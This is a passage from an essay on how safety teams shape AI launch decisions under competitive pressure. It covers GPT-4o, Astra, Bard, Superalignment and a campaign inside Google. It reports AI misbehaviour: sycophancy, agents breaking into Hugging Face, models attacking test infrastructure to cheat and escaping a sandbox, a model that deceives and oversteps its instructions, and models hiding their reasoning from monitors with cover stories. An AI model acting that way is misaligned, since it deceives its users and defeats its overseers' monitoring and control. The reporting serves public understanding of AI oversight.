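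OpenAI's reviewers had little time to examine GPT-4o before the company launched it on 13 May 2024. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski reported in The Washington Post that July that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a date leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one employee told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

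A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, was less harsh. This person said the team had completed the tests, but the schedule was tight and they were rethinking how to do them. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had also held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work.

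Deepa Seetharaman also reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. Even so, the rushed review probably didn't let a dangerous model through. In its published safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI put persuasion on the border of "medium", and the framework then in force allowed the company to release any model rated medium or lower. A longer review would most likely have led to the same decision.

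OpenAI can fairly say that it followed its own rules, but the reviewers were complaining about the schedule. With the date fixed and the party planned, probably only an alarming result could have delayed the launch. The board committee that now oversees major releases played no part, because OpenAI did not announce it until later that month.

### The update that "felt" off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT even though its reviewers had raised a doubt about it. The rollout finished on 25 April. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

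OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* is the best account of the decision. The update had passed the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and hadn't named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

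Leadership went with the good numbers over an uneasy feeling, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". One probable cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept it in check. The live comparison had a similar flaw, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to prefer the version that flatters them.

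Testers often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every launch on those grounds would release very little, so it would be unfair to treat OpenAI's decision to launch as contempt for the reviewers. OpenAI later changed its rules, promising to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when comparison tests with users look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. The Preparedness Framework didn't cover any of this because flattery isn't one of the dangers it tracks.

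### Contracts that Google and Microsoft refused

Some reviews have ended in a refusal. In September 2021, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that a financial firm had asked Google's cloud division for AI to help decide whom to lend to. A committee discussed the request for weeks and turned it down because the system would have learned from past lending and might have repeated past discrimination by race and gender. Google had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year. The committee now ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until it could resolve the problem, which saved reviewers from repeating the argument with each new customer.

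Microsoft refused two requests for face recognition, according to a talk by its president, Brad Smith, that Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in April 2019. A California police force wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft declined because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men and would have led officers to hold innocent women and minorities too often. It also refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a group that rates political freedom, had classed as not free. It did agree to supply an American prison, because it believed that the setting was limited and that the technology would make the prison safer.

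These accounts are believable, even though they come from executives, who naturally choose refusals that reflect well on the company. The prison deal suggests that Microsoft was weighing each case, and Google gave up a whole line of business for a time.

The refusals were also easier than stopping a frontier model release. Each deal was a small part of the company's revenue, nobody had built the product yet, and there was no launch date to meet. The project couldn't go ahead without the committee's approval, so it waited if the committee needed another week to decide.

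### The Astra pause and delay

The strongest example of a frontier lab restraining itself is OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026. Two separate events overlapped that summer, so it is easy to overstate the review's effect.

In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while engineers strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research computers. OpenAI later explained that the pause followed the break-in and that Astra had played no part in that incident.

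The second event came on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from its own tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

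On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the decision had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI based its case for release on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems.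 Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI judged this sufficient. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it announced the release with tighter limits on advanced hacking features in its *Safety overview* (2026). Its August statements gave no original release date, so it is hard to say how long the delay was.

A rule written in advance appears to have changed what OpenAI did, and few launch reviews offer better evidence of such an effect. But the April 2025 framework had no standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to add one before any model reached that level. Instead, the company strengthened its requirements and judged Astra against them within the same few weeks. The requirements may well be good, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security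 Institute and Apollo Research. Even so, OpenAI was writing the requirements while it already had a valuable model waiting for release.

The break-in also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Leadership had just been publicly embarrassed over AI agents and hacking, so it already had reason to be careful about the next model. Without the incident, the same test result might have met more resistance.

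At the end of September OpenAI went further and gave up a release planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay amid a wider industry push to slow down. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task.

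These were faults of behaviour, like the flattery of 2025, but this time they stopped the launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not make it. The objection is sound even if every decision so far has been right, because the same executives could decide differently next time and no outsider would have a vote.

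### What separates a working review from a formality

Timing explains much of whether a review can stop a release. Google's committee considered the lending system before anyone had built it, and OpenAI caught Astra's hacking ability while the model was still in development. GPT-4o's testers came in when the launch date was already fixed. A review that starts late can still work, as the cancelled GPT-6.1 launch suggests, but the reviewers then have to block a release that people are already counting on. OpenAI has been moving its checks earlier. In November 2026, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring for models that only its own staff use.

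The kind of evidence a review accepts matters too. In April 2025 the testers were right, but they had no measurements to counter the product team's. By September 2026 OpenAI had tests for deception and overstepping, and a bad result on them was enough to stop a release. Companies therefore need to build tests before a dispute starts. They also need a way to act on problems they can't yet measure. OpenAI's promise to give weight to testers' impressions is an attempt at this, but it will be hard to keep when the measured results look excellent.

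Releases also differ in who has to prove their case. Testers of the flattering update had to show that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not show that the model was below the Critical level. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon.

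OpenAI now applies the same principle to its research computers. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without having to persuade an executive first. False alarms will interrupt expensive work, so OpenAI will probably face pressure to loosen the rule.

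Finally, an override should leave a record that someone not involved in the decision can read. OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test by chance. At Google, a manager reportedly softened a risk assessment of the Bard chatbot before its launch in 2023, and a record changed in that way is misleading. OpenAI's internal records should show what its advisory group advised on Astra, but the company's public statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September 2026 do not mention the group. The group may have asked for the delay or for a longer one, or leadership may have acted before the group met.

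Outside assessors could make overrides harder to hide. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The assessors will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. The chief executive still decides whether to launch, but if the assessors can publish a finding that leadership dislikes, the chief executive will at least have to overrule it in public.

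## How competition between labs shrinks a team's influence

Race pressure is the loss a lab expects if it delays while its rivals do not. When a rival releases a better model, the lab has more to lose by following the rules of a launch review, even though the rules haven't changed. Race pressure strongly affects responsible AI teams because they often ask for more time.

### From a rival's launch to a weaker review

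Competition makes delaying a launch more expensive. Suppose reviewers want four more weeks to test a model. If nobody else sells anything like it, the company loses four weeks of sales but keeps its customers. If a rival has just launched a similar model, the company will also permanently lose some customers, who will build their own products on the rival's model.

When a competitor makes a breakthrough, leadership often moves up its own release date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes companies that respond with a quick release and often cut short the safety tests they had planned.

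A short deadline also makes it harder for reviewers to prove that a problem is real. In two months they can follow up a strange result and find out whether it matters. If they have only a week, all they can show an executive is the result itself, and the executive can reasonably say that it proves nothing.

Computing power and staff then move towards the product. Chips and engineers assigned to safety experiments aren't available to train the next model. A product team can usually estimate what a thousand extra chips would earn. Safety researchers often want the chips to find out whether there is a problem at all, which is harder to justify. If they don't get the chips, they run fewer experiments and bring less evidence to the next review.

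Marks, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, another researcher, who left Anthropic after four months, said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. But he was warning about the future, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

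### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

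A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team dislikes losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one version of the model, every team knows how capable the others are. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

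- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the runner-up, so the runner-up expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up for being Δ behind, it must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ, so it expects about s − Δ.

Undercutting pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the most safety the leader can afford is s = min(1, Δ/e). With a lead of Δ = 0.2, this gives:

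| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

With e = 0.4, for example, the runner-up expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it undercuts, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.36 from losing and 0.4 from undercutting, so it would race.

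In this version, the threat of being overtaken is enough to make the leader take an 80% risk of disaster when e = 1, even though the runner-up never overtakes.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is about 67% if they know each other's capability and 50% if they don't even know their own. With five teams, the figures are 83% and 80%. Labs today know a lot about each other's capabilities because they publish test scores with every launch. The result doesn't cover sharing safety findings, so it is no argument against publishing them.

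### What the model leaves out

The model has one race and one winner, but real labs release new AI systems every few months, and the lab in second place still earns money. The model also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the lab that caused it as for anyone else. That may be true of a catastrophe, but when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, most of the harm falls on the user. For everyday harms, a lab therefore has even more reason to skimp on precautions than the model suggests. On the other hand, the model gives a lab no way to win customers by being careful.

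For responsible AI teams, the model's biggest omission is politics inside the firm. Each "team" in the model is an entire lab that acts as a single decision-maker. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and has chosen a safety level of s = 0.5. At the runner-up, an executive who dreads losing (e = 1) expects a payoff of 0.3 from undercutting and 0 from losing, and so wants to race. A safety researcher at the same lab has friends at the leading lab and minds losing less (e = 0.3). The researcher expects 0.35 from letting the leader win, and so would rather hold back. Both calculations are correct, so the company's decision depends on who has the authority, a factor the model leaves out.

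*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who consider coming second infinitely bad, and who therefore race however large the catastrophe might be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants were playing a simplified game, but the finding suggests that safety staff will have the most trouble at a lab that is behind.

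### Google hurries Bard out

Google in the winter of 2022–23 fits that prediction well. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had no comparable consumer product. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. The workers said leadership declared a "code red" in December and became more willing to take risks.

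That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and Gennai told the group that the company might have to lower some of its standards. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Staff responsible for safety and ethics also said they had been told not to get in the way of the new generative AI tools.

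Google asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard, before release. One wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were poor.

In March, two reviewers tried to stop Google from launching Bard, The New York Times reported in an article quoted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* and reposted by Communications Today. They concluded in their risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. According to the Times, Gennai removed their recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

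Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

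Both accounts may be largely true, since Gennai could have added risks to the list and still removed the sentence that mattered most. Her own explanation shows that the word "experiment" had changed the reviewers' job, so they could describe the dangers but no longer had any say on the launch. This change didn't require abolishing the review or rewriting the AI Principles.

Bard's launch was limited, and some Google employees believed it was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbots, also saw benefits in the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could hardly get access to the company's best models. Google may have moved too slowly before ChatGPT and then rushed after it came out.

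Competition added to the troubles of an ethics staff that was already weak. Bloomberg's sources traced the decline to the departures in 2020 and 2021 of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team. Most ethics reviews of products were voluntary both before and after ChatGPT's release.

### OpenAI's missing 20%

OpenAI was ahead of its rivals in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to that.

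The Superalignment team got its computing power from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra between budgets, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

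The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. It also referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total doubled, a fully kept promise would come to only 10% of the new total. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, gives the team's actual share as about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That could have been consistent with the promise if the rest was due later, but OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, before providing the rest.

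Race pressure explains only part of the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power. OpenAI had the lead, and in the model a bigger lead results in more safety. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work at the company. Sources said he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win the argument over chips. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start.

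When Leike resigned and complained in public, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and set out a different approach. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. This is a respectable view of safety research, and some of the refusals may have reflected it, but it also favours the safety work that helps to ship the next product.

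### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, it removed the commitment to pause on its own. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* described the new position as a choice to race competitors rather than delay risky AI.

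Race pressure changed a written rule here, whereas at Google it had changed only how people applied one. The reasoning is close to the model's. If a careful lab stops and a less careful one takes the lead, the world may be no safer, and the careful lab has lost its business. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must still consent to some decisions based on this reasoning, but safety staff have lost a condition that the company had already accepted.

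Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, replied that companies had created the race themselves by delaying regulation for years. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

Anthropic has still slowed down since dropping the promise. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the main reasons were the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Six weeks is a serious delay at the current pace of development, but it was leadership's choice, and the 2026 policy would also have allowed them to go ahead.

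### The Pentagon finds another supplier

Around the same time, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

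Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, which she thought were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings applied only while the lawsuits continued. Even a complete victory would protect Anthropic only from punishment, since no court was likely to stop the Pentagon from buying from another company.

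Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses, but a competitor's model was available the same day, so Anthropic's leadership and safety staff could want the same thing and still not get it. Google also took a Pentagon contract in 2026, though some of its staff objected. An executive who has watched this happen will find "if we don't, they will" very persuasive the next time an employee objects to a contract.

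However, refusing seems to have made at least some consumers like Anthropic more. In the days after the dispute, the company's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

### Fear of the unreleased models

By late 2026 the argument had moved from products to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

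Labs have relied on models writing out their reasoning so that a monitor can catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. But according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". A reviewer who must prove harm then has worse evidence as well as less time.

Employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited a delay in training a recent model.

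The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Still, two dozen people is a lot for a report of this kind, and neither company denied that the debate was happening.

Part of the debate was about whether to keep the best models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so it can keep racing without a launch. A responsible AI team whose formal powers begin only at launch would then have no formal say over the most dangerous models.

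Both companies also have investors to reassure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. That week Anthropic updated its models, partly in response to complaints that they cost too much and refused too many requests. Anthropic has since gone public. Public companies face questions about growth every quarter, and investors can see a delay's effect on the accounts much more easily than the value of preventing a disaster.

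### The executives' case for staying in front

Executives have a serious argument for keeping up with rivals, and Amodei (2026) gives probably the fullest version of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Several organisations can build powerful AI, and the danger depends heavily on how they build it. A lab at or near the front can show that careful methods work, attract the best researchers, and influence the law. If it stops, it loses that influence, while less careful companies or authoritarian states continue.

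Amodei hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

One recent event supports him. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and by November OpenAI had announced its own embedded assessors. (The White House had urged similar steps across the industry, so Anthropic's example may not deserve all the credit.)

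This reasoning can justify any concession. Suppose leadership wants to drop a two-week test. By this reasoning it should, because losing the test does little harm, while falling behind would put all of the lab's influence at risk. The next month, the same comparison justifies an earlier launch, and then a contract that staff dislike. If influence always outweighs the concession, the lab keeps its influence but ends up with the same practices as its competitors.

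Amodei would reply that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that it would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He may well mean it, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion are under the most pressure not to. A condition for stopping that is written in advance and that someone else can check guards against that pressure better than good intentions do, and Anthropic had such a condition until February 2026.

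It is also doubtful that racing always benefits the lab that races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, overstates the gains of winning and ignores much of the risk. The comparison also treats the other side's choice as fixed, although racing makes opponents more likely to race. An executive who races because they believe a rival will never slow down may be helping to make that true. Coxon described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI inside Anthropic. In the 2013 model, that corresponds to a high e, which can reduce the amount of safety a given lead allows from a lot to very little.

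Labs can also slow down under pressure, as OpenAI did with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said it didn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down anyway, while many observers thought Anthropic was ahead. This goes against the experiment in which those who fell behind took more risks. OpenAI's written threshold and the embarrassment of the Hugging Face break-in probably led it to slow down.

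### Executives ask for limits on everyone

If delay hurts a lab because its rivals keep going, a limit that binds all of them should reduce the harm. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The reason it gives is that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include some of the labs' leaders, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

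In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

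Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. A slower race appeals to whoever is in front, which is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

OpenAI's leaders made their own proposals in November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared number would make it easier for labs to check one another, but some kinds of training can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. A week later, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence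 becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew.

On the same day, 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole industry. Most of these need a law or an international agreement. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

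Safety staff would gain a lot from a limit that bound every lab. If all labs had to wait four weeks before a release, a team could ask for four weeks of testing without driving customers to a rival. For now, the only limits are those each company imposes on itself. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its reviewers get two weeks without having to negotiate with a product manager, but the rule does not cover public releases, and Anthropic can drop it if a rival pulls ahead.

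## The campaign inside Google against its 2026 Pentagon contract

On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI models for classified work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent the previous two months trying to stop the deal. He left in June and in July published *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), which describes whom he asked for help, what he asked for and what responses he got.

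Few campaigns at a frontier lab have been recorded in such detail, but the record comes from one man, Turner. He doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and he warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of them. News reports confirm the signing, the staff letter and the main contract terms. Turner's job was research, and he campaigned outside Google's formal review of contracts, so he had to rely on persuasion at each step.

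### The rule that Google removed

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to keep the lab's technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, Google published its AI Principles. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates accepted international norms. That year DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Google's Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human.

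Google deleted that section on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

Staff who objected to a project could no longer cite the list and had to argue that the project's harms were too great to be justified by its benefits. On a classified project, there may be nobody at Google who knows what the harms are. The 2018 pledge still stood, but it bound only the people and organisations that had signed it, and Google had no procedure for enforcing it.

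At a DeepMind town hall in January 2026, vice-president Tom Lue told staff that the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report relayed by TechSpot. The Pentagon already used Google's Gemini models on unclassified systems. Turner was trying to reverse a course that leadership had announced before he started.

### One executive instead of a petition

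Turner first campaigned over immigration enforcement. In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Turner guessed that it could also ignore the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers, but not the loss of a few people it couldn't replace. The most valuable of these was Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had publicly criticised the immigration raids.

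On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, asking whether Dean also wanted Google to stop this work and how to help. Dean suggested emailing Hassabis, Google CEO Sundar Pichai and Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian. Pichai and Kurian could have ended the sales. None of the three replied. Turner then asked Dean for a lunch meeting, and Dean agreed to one in March.

### Asking famous scientists for help

The campaign changed on 25 February, when Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic two days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google was also negotiating with the Pentagon, and Turner wanted Google to refuse as well. He was at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a good place to look for allies.

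Turner asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, for a public statement. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Turner then approached Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association. At the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said the association would probably poll its members about supporting Anthropic. When Turner asked what he would say to Google and OpenAI, Russell replied that whether they took the same stand seemed to be up to them.

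The poll never took place. Over the following days, the association's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, told Turner that the association needed more time, that it didn't know which principle to cite, and finally that it no longer needed to speak because Anthropic had issued its own statement. For two months Turner kept asking, and said that even private introductions to Google's executives would help, but he got none.

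An association founded in 2024 had some reason not to challenge the US government at two days' notice, but that doesn't explain the two months that followed. Neither Russell nor Bengio could have granted what Turner wanted anyway. At best, they could have influenced people at Google who might then have influenced Pichai.

### Raising the cost of signing

Turner worked inside Google at the same time. On 26 February he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He kept posting in the channel, where senior people could read his arguments without his presuming to advise them directly. He also critiqued the protections in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract so that colleagues would recognise similar ones if Google offered them. As Turner understood it, Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he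 noted who had left hearts and approached them privately about a petition.

The petition was addressed to Dean, who couldn't grant it but might be able to persuade Pichai. It asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed basic limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner counted about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* puts the number at over 100. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they asked only for protection for Americans to improve their chances. Turner later regretted that they had given ground before anyone else had made an offer. Ethics staff at other companies had similarly narrowed requests that they expected a product team to refuse.

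Dean responded publicly in early March by signing an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders, supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, after Turner approached him. The New York Times, as quoted by Turner, reported on 18 March that Google employees' part in the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on the company. These officials remembered that Google had abandoned a military contract in 2018 and feared it might do so again.

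The brief is the only step for which there is outside evidence of an effect. It made Pentagon officials warier of Google, but there is no sign that it made Google's leadership more cautious about working with the Pentagon. It may even have given Google a reason to offer the Pentagon reassuring terms.

Turner also sent memos to Google's lawyers urging the company to file its own brief, since the government could use the same threat against Google next. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

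### Managers promise that Google will hold firm

All through March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, arguing that leadership cared about these issues too and wouldn't sign a deal for "all lawful use". Turner wrote a memo explaining why he expected leadership to sign. Google had given way to the government when much less was at stake, it held many government contracts, and it was facing antitrust cases. He showed the memo to several people and, as far as he could tell, persuaded none of them.

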